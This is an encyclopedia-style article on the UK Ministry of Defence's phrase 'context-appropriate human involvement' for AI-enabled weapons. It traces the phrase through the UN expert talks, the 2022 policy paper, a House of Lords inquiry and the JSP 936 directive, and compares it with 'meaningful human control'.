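# "Context-appropriate human involvement": the UK's phrase for human control of military AI

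## The debate on human control of weapons and the UK position before 2022

The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term "context-appropriate human involvement" for what it requires of weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify, select and attack targets. People must shape the weapon's behaviour, in ways and at times that depend on the system and its use. The ministry adopted the phrase in June 2022, in a policy paper on military AI, and uses it to distinguish the AI-enabled weapons the UK allows itself from the "fully autonomous weapon systems" it says it will not develop. British diplomats also use it at the United Nations, where states have argued since 2014 about whether such weapons need their own rules. By 2022 the debate over human control was almost ten years old, and most of the objections to the UK's phrase come from it.

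### Autonomous weapons and the law

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such a weapon need not be new or especially sophisticated. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, has worked this way for decades. Once the crew puts it into automatic mode, its radar searches for approaching objects, its computer checks whether their speed and course fit those of a threat, and the gun fires if they do. Nobody approves each burst, because the missile may be seconds away. *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts's submission to a House of Lords inquiry, gives the Phalanx as an example of the air defences that have long protected UK forces from attacks that a slower response could not stop.

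The crew still control a good deal, because they know what sort of object sets off the gun and decide where and for how long it stays on automatic. According to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, the usual argument that such weapons are lawful depends on the operator's understanding of the sensor and control over when and where it runs.

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. This second rule, proportionality, has no formula, so someone has to weigh the harm against the advantage, and lawyers and governments disagree about how to do so.

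Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful before they use it. The then defence minister Goldie (2022) explained in a parliamentary answer, *Autonomous Weapons*, that serving military lawyers at the ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out these reviews in the UK. The campaigners complained in 2013 that the UK did not release the results. A reviewer can test whether a rifle shoots straight, but the lawfulness of an autonomous weapon depends heavily on what it encounters after launch. Some campaigners and a few governments have therefore questioned whether better national reviews are the right answer to autonomy, as the campaign group Article 36 (2016) told delegates in a briefing paper.

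### The UN expert group and its consensus rule

The main forum for this debate is the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems ("the UN expert group"). It meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Informal meetings began in 2014, and the group first met in November 2017.

The international talks on autonomous weapons decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Eighty-eight states attended the August 2018 session, and 26 countries had by then called for a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons. In *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, names Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States as the five states that opposed work on a treaty, a political declaration or any other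 new measure. The talks ran until 1.15 in the morning of an unscheduled sixth day and produced one recommendation, to continue exploring options. The UK was not among the five, but it told the meeting that it was not prepared to move to a negotiating mandate.

The rule probably also affects vocabulary, because a term that each government can interpret in its own way is more likely to be accepted in Geneva than one with a fixed meaning.

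### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36, named after the review clause, called in March 2012 for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. To define what the ban would cover, it proposed in April 2013 that every individual attack must be under "meaningful human control". Moyes (2016), the group's managing partner, writes in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that the group coined the phrase.

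The 2013 paper set three minimum requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive act. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 wanted meaningful control over each individual attack. It accepted that one attack might include several target objects, but argued that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each call for their own timely judgement.

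Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, gave two premises for adding "meaningful" to "human control". The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer signals it, without clarity or awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. On this view, having a human in the loop is not enough to make control meaningful.

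Human control can also be inadequate even when people set sensible limits on a weapon. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, evidence to the same Lords inquiry by Enemark, a professor of international relations, gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over a large area until it detects an enemy radar and then crashes into it. People set the area and the time limit. But if civilians come close to the radar during the flight, the Harpy is apparently not designed to deactivate itself, and operators cannot always deactivate it remotely. Enemark considers this too little control, even though the weapon's only intended targets are machines.

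In *Human control for human rights*, a report from the August session, Acheson (2018) described the need for meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions as more or less a point of consensus, but states disagreed about what counted as "meaningful". Japan thought a machine could select the target so long as a person initiated the attack, while other states wanted people to control both steps. According to *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the UK defence scientists Boardman and McNeish, a number of states objected that the term was too ambiguous for making policy or law. Under such a term, two states could sign the same treaty and still disagree about whether a crew that switches the Phalanx to automatic an hour before a missile arrives has meaningful control of the shot.

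The United States preferred a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which it took from its own military directive. According to the US Government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the wording reflects a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting. Other delegations preferred other terms. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) lists the adjectives "substantive", "meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient", and eight nouns, including "control", "judgment", "supervision" and "involvement", the noun the UK chose in 2022.

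The complaint about vagueness is fair, but it is weaker than it seems, because proportionality is also vague and armed forces have worked with it for decades. More technical work does not remove the problem either. A NATO research group tried to turn human control into engineering requirements, including one that a system must give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand the situation and act. As Boardman and McNeish show, the group left the amount in square brackets for each project to fill in. No single number of seconds would suit both a ship's gun and a slow surveillance drone. It matters more who sets the time and whether anyone outside the project can check it.

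### The UK's high threshold

In March 2013 the defence minister Lord Astor promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's doctrine was less reassuring. A 2011 Joint Doctrine Note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to a human. It said this would be "entirely legal" provided the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles and the rules of engagement.

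The ministry saw obstacles in testing, which would be slow and very expensive, and in proportionality, which would require sophisticated judgement, probably from some form of artificial intelligence that it expected to be available in less than 15 years. It thought a degree of autonomous operation was probably already achievable against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings. Article 36 objected that the note treated a moral judgement as a software problem, and found no guidance in it on how tightly people had to define the target or the surroundings before letting a machine fire.

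The UK also defined autonomy more narrowly than the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions. In UK doctrine, an autonomous system was one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of deciding on a course of action without depending on human oversight and control. Such a machine would work out how to achieve what its commander wants, much like a junior officer. The ICRC's definition, which UNA-UK (2018) quoted in a briefing, covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, regardless of how intelligent it is.

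The two tests classify real weapons differently. The Phalanx is autonomous under the Red Cross definition but not under the UK's, because it cannot understand anyone's intent. In oral evidence to the UK Parliament, the Red Cross witness said that its definition covered warship air defences and the systems that protect tanks from incoming fire, and that even a mine would fit as a very rudimentary case. Hardly any existing weapon met the British test, and Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* pointed out that the ministry itself had said that machines meeting it might never be possible. A promise not to develop them therefore barely restricted the UK. The aircraft in the 2011 note, which fired on its own sensors at a type of target it had been told to look for, might not have been covered by the promise.

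A narrow definition had the practical advantage of keeping guns like the Phalanx well clear of any ban. But states that adopt a broad definition need not ban everything it covers. They could agree that the Phalanx is autonomous and also agree to keep it. Enemark makes a related complaint about the Geneva talks, where disagreement over what "autonomy" means has often displaced discussion of which weapons should be allowed and why.

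The ministry's position began to shift in 2018. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) found "welcome flexibility" in a new concept note on human-machine teaming and attributed much of it to pressure from the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence.

### Control across a weapon's lifecycle

Meanwhile, British officials in Geneva were working on a different question, that of when in a weapon's life people control it. Their answer, the lifecycle approach, holds that people exercise control from design and testing through to deployment, not only at the moment of attack.

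The approach is best known from a fan-shaped diagram of "human-machine touchpoints", which delegates nicknamed the "sunrise". Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India prepared the first version, a slide with four phases, for the April 2018 session of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, which he chaired. The UK then submitted a working paper, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, for the August session. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists it separately from the chair's slides, and Acheson reports that it added a stage at each end. The UK's 2020 expert paper, *The human role in autonomous warfare*, included a six-stage diagram with example activities around the stages and wider influences, such as regulation and standards, around those.

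With a ship's defensive gun as the example, the chair's four phases and the UK's two additions look like this:

| Stage | Who put it in the diagram | One human decision |
|---|---|---|
| National policy | UK | Ministers decide whether the navy may have a gun that fires without approval for each shot. |
| Research and development | Chair | Engineers decide what the operator can see of the system's workings and how to interrupt it. |
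| Testing, evaluation and review | Chair | Military lawyers decide whether the navy could use the gun lawfully. |
| Deployment, command and control | Chair | A commander decides where, and for how long, the gun may run on automatic. |
| Use and abort | Chair | The operator decides whether to activate it and whether to override it. |
| Damage assessment and lessons learned | UK | Reviewers decide whether it behaved as intended and what to change. |

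Boardman and McNeish argue that control in advance may be the only kind available when an enemy jams the link to the weapon, an attack comes too fast for anyone to react, or there are more systems than people to watch them. An operator who can intervene but does not understand why the system is behaving as it does is also a weak safeguard, a problem that good design can reduce.

The weakness of early-stage control is that an engineer or lawyer working years before an attack cannot know who will be next to the target. In Article 36's *Letter to the UK government* of November 2020, campaigners welcomed the 2020 paper but objected that it relied on the early stages. Their standard applied to individual attacks, and a well-run design process does not meet it by itself. The lifecycle approach is compatible with that standard only if a decision at one of the first four stages cannot replace a missing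 one when the weapon is in use, and the diagram does not show whether it can.

The UK's statements in Geneva were more demanding than its definition. Moyes (2020), in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response*, found that the UK consistently said people can exert control by limiting the kinds of target a system responds to, where and how long it operates, and how many times it may apply force. The UK also recognised that different contexts call for different limits, which is most of what "context-appropriate" means. Moyes thought the UK obscured this useful material by insisting that existing law was enough. Even if the UK believed the law required a commander to fix the area and duration of an attack, other states did not necessarily agree, and that disagreement was evidence that the law was unclear.

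In a January 2021 reply to campaigners, the UK Ministry of Defence (2021) wrote that its policy on fully autonomous weapon systems had not changed and that its weapons would always be under human control. It wanted more work on human-machine interaction across the lifecycle. It said that a binding treaty that hampered legitimate technology would be "counterproductive" and that discussions should continue in the UN expert group.

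## The 2022 policy paper and the criticism it drew, 2022 to early 2024

The UK Ministry of Defence published its new policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, on 15 June 2022, seventeen months after that reply. The policy covers every military use of AI, from office software to missiles, and deals with weapons mainly on a single page and in a one-page annex. The ministry does not rule out AI in weapons but sets one condition: weapons that "identify, select and attack targets" need "context-appropriate human involvement".

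As written, the condition applies only to weapons that identify, choose and attack targets. It does not cover software that only identifies a possible target and leaves a person to choose and attack it, although the ministry's general ethical principles for AI still apply.

### Supervision or parameters

The ministry says the involvement "could" take the form of real-time human supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a ...", meaning limits that people fix in advance. It does not list these limits, but for a gun like the Phalanx they would presumably include the speed and course of the objects it may fire at. The ministry joins the two forms with "or", so a weapon can meet the condition with nobody watching it.

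The ministry says people can exert "satisfactory and rigorous" control without always supervising in real time, and that insisting on such supervision might needlessly limit what a weapon can do. Its example is a ship attacked with hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship may need defences that detect the threat and open fire faster than a human could react. This is a good argument against token supervision, since a sailor who has no time to act adds nothing. But it is also about the easiest case, because the targets are missiles and there are usually few civilians nearby. The example does not show whether parameters alone would be enough for a weapon that searches for and attacks vehicles on the edge of a town.

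The ministry leaves such questions to case-by-case decisions modelled on legal review. Every new weapon goes through an Article 36 review, and the ministry promises to determine the necessary human involvement "similarly systematically". But a legal reviewer decides whether the law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances, while the only standard for human involvement is the word "appropriate". The ministry does not say who will make that decision or whether anyone outside the ministry will see the result.

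The ministry chose not to set a minimum, warning that "early self-imposed limitations" would be arbitrary and soon out of date. It compared AI to electricity, saying that planners of a large system deal with electrical hazards during design, manufacture and use rather than first debating whether electric power makes the system unsafe. One of the ministry's ethical principles does provide a check. The "duty holder", the person formally responsible for a system, should not accept that responsibility unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. This gives the duty holder grounds to refuse a weapon, though the judgement stays inside the ministry.

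### Annex C and the ethics panel

In Annex C, on lethal autonomous weapons, the UK Ministry of Defence writes that AI might enable a weapon to find and attack its own targets without context-appropriate human involvement, and says of this, "That is not acceptable". It then says that the UK has no fully autonomous weapon systems and no intention of developing them. A fully autonomous weapon therefore appears to be one that lacks context-appropriate human involvement. This definition replaces the older test of whether a machine could understand its commander's intent. It makes the promise depend on the ministry's own judgement, because a weapon does not count as fully autonomous once the ministry decides that the human involvement in it is appropriate.

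The UK takes a stricter position in the next paragraph of the annex than in the main text. It opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". "Meaningful" is the campaigners' word, but here it describes involvement, not control, and the ministry does not define it. "Throughout their lifecycle" could mean that people must be involved at every stage, including the attack, or that involvement can be spread over the weapon's life, so that careful testing and tight parameters make up for having nobody in charge of the shot. The hypersonic example fits the first reading only if switching the system on counts as involvement in the attack.

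The ministry consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months on its general ethical principles. It also had an AI ethics panel, whose members included Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. The panel could only advise, and it had met three times. According to Annex B, it had no part in creating the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

### The first objections

Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign responded the same month in Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*. They welcomed the recognition that there is a line machines should not cross, and were glad the old definition was gone, but objected that the ministry had not said where that line was. They wrote that context-appropriate human involvement "could mean almost anything" and that the ministry was in effect telling the public to "leave it to us".

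The critics said the policy did not mention human control over how long and over what area a weapon operates. They also said it did not require users to understand the weapon's target profile, which is the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack, or what else might match that pattern. Their other objection was that it did not address whether a machine may identify people and fire on them automatically.

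"Almost anything" is a slight exaggeration, since the rule excludes a weapon with neither a supervisor nor parameters, though few armed forces would want one. The policy's failure to mention limits on time and area is odder, because British officials had been naming those limits in Geneva for years. "Operational parameters" probably includes both, but an officer could not tell from the policy whether those limits were compulsory.

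In September 2022 a member of the Lords asked how the ministry would give its officials and officers operational guidance on which weapons and uses were acceptable. Goldie answered that the ministry was "currently exploring processes" for delivering the policy, and that these would include "further elaboration" of the phrase. For particular weapons she pointed to Article 36 reviews, whose findings feed into the instructions for using each system. Three months after publishing the policy, the ministry apparently still had no guidance on how to apply it. It did not publish its binding directive, JSP 936, until November 2024.

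Ministers meanwhile repeated the phrase. Forces News' *UK has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapon systems* reports a 2023 Commons exchange in which the former cabinet minister Theresa Villiers asked James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control. Cartlidge replied with the 2022 wording, which does not include the word "direct".

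Article 36 tried to get more specific answers. Minor, in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, which she submitted for the group in April 2023, set out twelve questions that it had first published in 2019. Five describe weapons that find and attack targets by sensor and ask whether the UK would accept them:

- weapons that identify people as targets by their biometrics;
- weapons that pick out groups by perceived race, gender or age;
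- weapons whose targets can change after activation without a person certifying the change;
- weapons whose users know the intended target but not the sensor readings that will identify it, as can happen with neural networks;
- weapons whose users do not know what else the system might mistake for a target.

The other seven concern whether certain requirements are reasonable. One is that a weapon should act soon enough after a person makes a legal judgement that the judgement still fits the situation. Another is that users should set how many times the weapon may apply force in one attack.

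Minor considered the UK's phrase "similar in content" to meaningful human control, so by this stage the group was objecting less to the wording than to the lack of detail. Her questions are a good test because the government could answer many of them without defining autonomy in general. For instance, it could have rejected targeting by race without any risk of restricting a gun that shoots at missiles. In its fullest account of the phrase, in February 2024, the government did not rule directly on any of the five cases, but it promised that commanders and operators would understand their systems' capabilities and limitations, which bears on the last two.

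### The House of Lords inquiry

Minor was writing to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, which the House set up in January 2023 at the suggestion of the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. Its members included Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) reports that the committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions.

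The lawyers at the first session disagreed about whether the UK needed a definition. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 23 March, Noam Lubell of the University of Essex argued against rushing into one. He said most definitions would include missiles in service since the 1980s, and any fixed wording would soon be out of date. He preferred to clarify what level of human involvement the law requires for every weapon, autonomous or not. Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London worried that a narrow definition would miss AI used earlier in the process, such as software that identifies a target for an ordinary fighter jet to attack. The ministry's condition has the same gap, because it covers only weapons that do all three tasks.

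Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, wanted a broad definition of autonomous weapons. She said the person who activates such a weapon does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where it will strike, and she wanted the definition to start from that fact. She would then prohibit two narrower groups: weapons whose effects people cannot predict and limit, and weapons that target people. The rest would remain legal, with limits on time, place and type of target. Lord Browne was also not persuaded by the case against defining autonomous weapons, and said legislators had to start somewhere.

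Lubell also asked of the UK's phrase, "At what stage does that come?" In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 29 June, Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who also worked with the Stop Killer Robots campaign, asked which contexts counted, who would decide what was appropriate, and how anyone would measure or verify it. She preferred "meaningful human control". She pointed out that context could change in a split second, for example when a person stops being a lawful target.

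Laura Nolan, a software engineer who also worked with the campaign, gave an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson of a machine failing to account for context. A navy pilot on a training exercise selected a dummy missile and fired. A simple automatic system on the aircraft detected that something was blocking the firing tube and switched to another, which held a live missile. The system worked as designed, but it could not detect that this was an exercise. The pilot had pressed the button, so human involvement at the moment of firing was not enough.

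Supervision has a similar weakness. Breeze (2023) warned in *Written evidence submitted to UK Parliament Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee* that the person in the loop may be working from information that an algorithm has already filtered. She cited the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its commanders relied on information from their systems. She did not discuss the UK's phrase.

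Christian Enemark was the most hopeful about the phrase. He told the June session that the UK was something of an international outlier on definitions, but that context-appropriate human involvement "could get some traction". It would help to work through what the phrase meant, he said, but "that work has yet to be done". In his written evidence, he gave an idea of what this work might involve. He distinguished "green-light" arrangements, in which the weapon holds fire until a person approves the target, from "red-light" ones, in which it attacks unless a person stops it. Which is acceptable would depend on whether the target is a person or an object and how many bystanders are likely to be nearby, and in some situations neither would be. This gives a context-dependent standard some content, though Enemark offered it as a way of applying meaningful human control, which he wanted the UK to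 adopt.

### What ministers told the committee

Cartlidge appeared before the committee on 7 September with Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second most senior civil servant. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day, Cartlidge called the phrase probably "one of the most important" that the committee would discuss, and used the Phalanx gun to explain it. He said the gun has to be switched on, because a commanding officer believes the situation calls for it. If it "could just choose to come on and engage", it would be fully autonomous. Lincoln added that humans are involved throughout the lifecycle, from design and policy to the rules of engagement, and that people had programmed the situations in which the gun would fire.

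Lord Fairfax raised a harder case. He asked whether, if 100,000 small drones attacked the UK and a person released a defensive swarm that then decided for itself how to fight them, the order to release it would be enough. Cartlidge called the question hypothetical, but said that if people had set tight parameters, the swarm would "arguably" be compatible with the policy. Fairfax repeated that his drones would be fully autonomous once released. Lincoln again referred to the lifecycle and the drones' design, then moved on to the Patriot air defence system in Ukraine.

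Neither man gave a plain yes or no, but their answers suggest that a weapon can choose and attack targets without further human action and still comply with the policy, provided that people set its limits and decided to use it. Cartlidge's example of a failure, a gun that switches itself on, is a weapon no navy is likely to want. The ministry had dropped its old definition of autonomy, but on this account its promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons still ruled out very little.

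Cartlidge said the main obstacle to a definition was the "unintended consequences" of a rigid wording, not the difficulty of writing one. He read out the American definition, which is close to the Red Cross one, and called it helpful. Lincoln said he had no objection in principle to a definition that was not too constraining, but that it partly depended on what people wanted to use it for.

### The committee's report and the government's reply

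The committee reported on 1 December 2023. In its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), it said it was surprised that the UK had no working definition of autonomous weapons and urged the government to adopt two. A "fully" autonomous weapon would be one that, once activated, can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have varying degrees of autonomy in those functions.

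The government already knew the first wording. As Minor had noted in April, a joint paper that the UK supported in Geneva that year used the same words for autonomous weapons in general. But adopting them at home as the test of full autonomy would have made it hard for the UK to keep saying that it had no fully autonomous weapons. A Phalanx in automatic mode seems to meet that test, at least if gunfire at a missile counts as lethal force.

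In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), published in February, the UK Ministry of Defence said it did not intend to adopt an official definition "at this time". The government had earlier told the committee that a narrow definition might date quickly and hold up international talks. Now it gave the blunter reason that many people in the debate treat any official definition as the first step towards a treaty banning certain weapons, which it saw as a threat to UK defence interests, particularly after Russia's attack on Ukraine. It also objected that the committee's wording was based on what a system could do, regardless of the controls on it, so a weapon might be banned for being capable of acting autonomously even if people always prevented it from doing so.

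The second objection has some merit, though the government could have addressed it by defining an autonomous mode of use instead of a type of weapon. The first objection is about treaty politics and does not show that the committee's definition was wrong.

The two sides were closer on human control. The committee noted the ministry's explanations of "context-appropriate" and "human involvement", and asked it to embed human control at every stage of a weapon's life, particularly in selecting and attacking targets. It also wanted a commitment to meaningful human control in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon the UK deploys. The government replied that it was already committed to meaningful human control, "through context-appropriate human involvement".

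It then explained that context includes the system's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the risks in how the system behaves, so a battle at sea might justify more autonomy than one in a city. Human involvement happens at the many points before, during and after use where qualified people "exercise judgement to influence, direct or limit" the system and its effects, as in the UK's earlier lifecycle papers. The government promised effective controls that would let commanders meet their legal duties. It set no minimum level of human involvement in selecting and attacking targets, the stage the committee had singled out.

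Its other replies on the control of weapons were mostly agreement in principle:

| What the committee asked for | What the government replied |
|---|---|
| Training that lets operators understand a weapon's limits and override it | It agreed, but said operators need less technical knowledge than engineers. |
| Proof to Parliament that legal reviews work for weapons that keep learning in service, with thresholds for a new review | It said a material change would call for a new review, but gave no thresholds. |
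| A swift international agreement that prohibits weapons unable to comply with the law | It said existing law was effective and preferred to continue in the UN expert group. |
| A wider remit for the ethics panel, covering autonomous weapons | It said the panel's terms of reference already covered them. |

The last reply seems inconsistent with the 2022 paper, in which the ministry said that the panel had not worked on this policy. Both statements could be true if the terms were wide enough to allow such work but the ministry had not made use of them.

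The missing definition was still drawing criticism when the Lords debated the report in April 2024. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), one speaker argued that the gap allowed the UK to assert that it had no fully autonomous weapons and would not develop any. In the same debate, the minister assured peers that the ministry would always have context-appropriate human involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control". That conclusion follows if "appropriate" means whatever is needed to keep control meaningful. But the 2022 paper also treats supervision as something that may reduce performance. If that counts towards what is appropriate, a weapon could have all the human involvement the ministry considers appropriate and still not be under meaningful human control.

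## How the UK explained the phrase in 2023 and 2024, and how it differs from meaningful human control

While the Lords committee was hearing witnesses in 2023, British officials were explaining the same policy to the UN expert group in Geneva. *Responsibility and Accountability*, one of several UK statements to the group that year, repeats a sentence from the 2022 ethical principles with one word changed. The UK Ministry of Defence had written that "the level of human control will vary" with the context and the system, and the statement replaces "control" with "involvement". A few lines earlier it makes a similar substitution, using "articulations of human involvement and risk ownership" where the ministry had written of "human control, responsibility and risk ownership".

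In both versions, the preceding sentence calls for a clear account of how people exercise "human control", and the altered sentence still ends by calling human judgement over outcomes essential, so the texts do not show a retreat from control. The ministry had also mixed "control" and "involvement" in 2022, when it described the challenge of "Human Control" as understanding the appropriate form of human involvement. The officials gave no reason for the change. They may have made it simply to match the policy's main phrase.

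Taken literally, the new sentence is stricter. A level of control that can vary can also fall, but if only the involvement varies, people might do different things with different weapons and still keep the same degree of control. The UK came close to this position a year later.

### The 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution under which governments sent the Secretary-General their views on autonomous weapons. The United Kingdom's four-page *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* goes further than the explanation Parliament had received in February. The Secretary-General summarised the replies in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), dated 1 July.

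The UK defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that operates "without context appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". It repeated its promise not to develop such a weapon and said that no other state should either. The second half of the definition is hard to apply, because the UK also insisted that human responsibility "cannot be removed", however autonomous the weapon. If so, no weapon could operate outside human responsibility. The UK may have meant a weapon for which nobody had assigned responsibility in practice, but it did not say so.

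As in its reply to Parliament, the UK listed purpose, surroundings, threat and system behaviour among the contextual factors that shape human involvement. It also named time and the regulatory environment, and ended with "and so on". The UK did not explain how each factor affects the human involvement needed. For example, a shortage of time could be a reason to do without supervision or a reason not to use the weapon. The UK also did not mention whether the target is a person or an object, which Enemark had suggested to the Lords as a test. Nor did it mention the number of civilians nearby, though that could come under surroundings.

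The people who influence, direct or limit the system must be "authorised, suitably qualified, and experienced", and limits fixed in advance can still be enough. But the UK partly answered the worry that careful engineering would replace decisions in the field. It required human involvement in both the development and the use of a weapon, so good testing would not be enough if no person decided to use the weapon. It also said that the lifecycle approach did not shift accountability from commanders to developers. Those who decide to use the weapon must be trained to know how to use it and what effect to expect.

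Most importantly, the UK wrote that context-appropriate human involvement "must result in meaningful human control", which must be "sufficient to satisfy our policies, ethical principles and obligations under IHL" (international humanitarian law). The UK was less firm on the last page, where it proposed work for the UN expert group. There it wrote of involvement "supporting" meaningful human control, which involvement can do without achieving that control.

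### JSP 936

In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence turned its policy into internal rules with *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. In the directive, "must" marks what is compulsory and "should" marks good practice. In the cover note, however, the ministry calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will.

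The ministry wrote that its policy rests on meaningful human control "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". In a footnote, it added that the involvement must achieve control over both the operation and the effects of an autonomous system.

The ministry declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, in its view, compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepted that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thought it "much more likely" that good design and procedure could fix them. This approach is reasonable for most software, but it makes it hard to clearly prohibit any weapon, even the one in Minor's questions that picks out groups by perceived race. The ministry's rules on bias and its legal duties would presumably stop that one.

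JSP 936 contains firmer requirements than the 2022 paper. For every agreed context of use, a team must state where people exercise context-appropriate human involvement and who is ultimately responsible. If the context changes, the team must review how people exert control. JSP 936 also requires measures to constrain the AI's behaviour, which "may be geospatial, temporal, or functional". Campaigners had complained in 2022 that the ministry did not mention limits on time and area. JSP 936 mentions them but lets each team choose which kind of limit to use.

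The directive also partly answers the question of who decides. Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve that use. The ministry's second permanent secretary, or in exceptional cases a minister, approves uses rated critical, while individual defence organisations handle those rated minor. All these people work in or run the ministry. The rating reflects the risk left after safeguards, so a dangerous weapon with convincing safeguards can be approved at a lower level.

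The directive defines an autonomous system as one that acts on high-level goals and can choose a course of action "without depending on human oversight and control". Machines that only follow pre-programmed actions count as automated instead. This is close to the definition the ministry had dropped in 2022. The definition does not determine which weapons the UK may have, because the directive applies at every level of autonomy.

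### How the two standards differ

The UK's stated goal is now the same as the campaigners', with human involvement as the means of achieving meaningful human control. Boardman and McNeish treat "meaningful/context appropriate human control" as one concept. The campaigners' standard is also partly about process. An essay published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, written by one of the originators of meaningful human control, describes this control as "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control".

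The campaign group Article 36 wanted the people responsible for an attack to know, among other things, why the system had suggested a particular object. In JSP 936, however, the ministry accepts that it may be "difficult or impossible" to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system, and relies instead on testing to show how well the system performs overall. If tests show that a system recognises tanks correctly 98 times in 100, the commander knows how far to trust it in general, but not whether it is right about the object it has just found.

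The UK also spreads human involvement over a weapon's whole life, while Article 36 calls for control over each attack. Moyes argues that humanitarian law already requires human judgement for each individual attack. He warns that without a requirement for substantial control, governments could define "an attack" so broadly that the legal judgement behind it would mean very little. The UK did not say in its 2024 submission how much one attack may include. It can still use the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" because, as Roff and Moyes acknowledge, not everyone who uses it means control over individual attacks.

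The third difference is who sets the rule. A government with much looser policies could adopt the UK's sentence about satisfying "our policies" and easily comply. Article 36's *Evaluating human control* instead calls for an international obligation to ensure meaningful human control and a ban on using systems without it. This obligation could work alongside national weapon reviews, since national reviewers could check each weapon against it, though the group notes that delegates have sometimes presented the two as opposites.

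The United Kingdom's *Risk mitigation and confidence-building measures*, another of the 2023 statements, argued against relying on a binding treaty. It said that a treaty could not by itself reduce risk or build confidence, because fast-moving technology needs rules tailored to each system and use. British officials preferred to collect good practice and write a manual on how existing law applies. This is a good case for a manual but a weak one against a treaty, and the officials said that agreeing on such measures would not rule out a treaty later.

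The UK's closest allies also have their own phrases. A 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, compares the British, American and NATO wordings and calls them "siblings". The article argues that the same law applies under all three, but that they imply different procedures, training and audits. If so, the choice of phrase matters less than the instructions for applying it.

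### The charge of circularity

The 2024 wording can be read as circular. UK policy requires context-appropriate human involvement, which must produce sufficient control, and control is sufficient if it satisfies, among other things, UK policy.

The best reply is that humanitarian law supplies an external standard, which the ministry cannot rewrite. The UK joined its three tests with "and", so a weapon that met every ministry policy but could not be used lawfully would still fail. The UK told the UN expert group in 2023, in *Application of International Humanitarian Law (IHL)*, that there was "no gap" in how the law applied to autonomous weapons, and that the law was robust because it did not depend on any particular technology.

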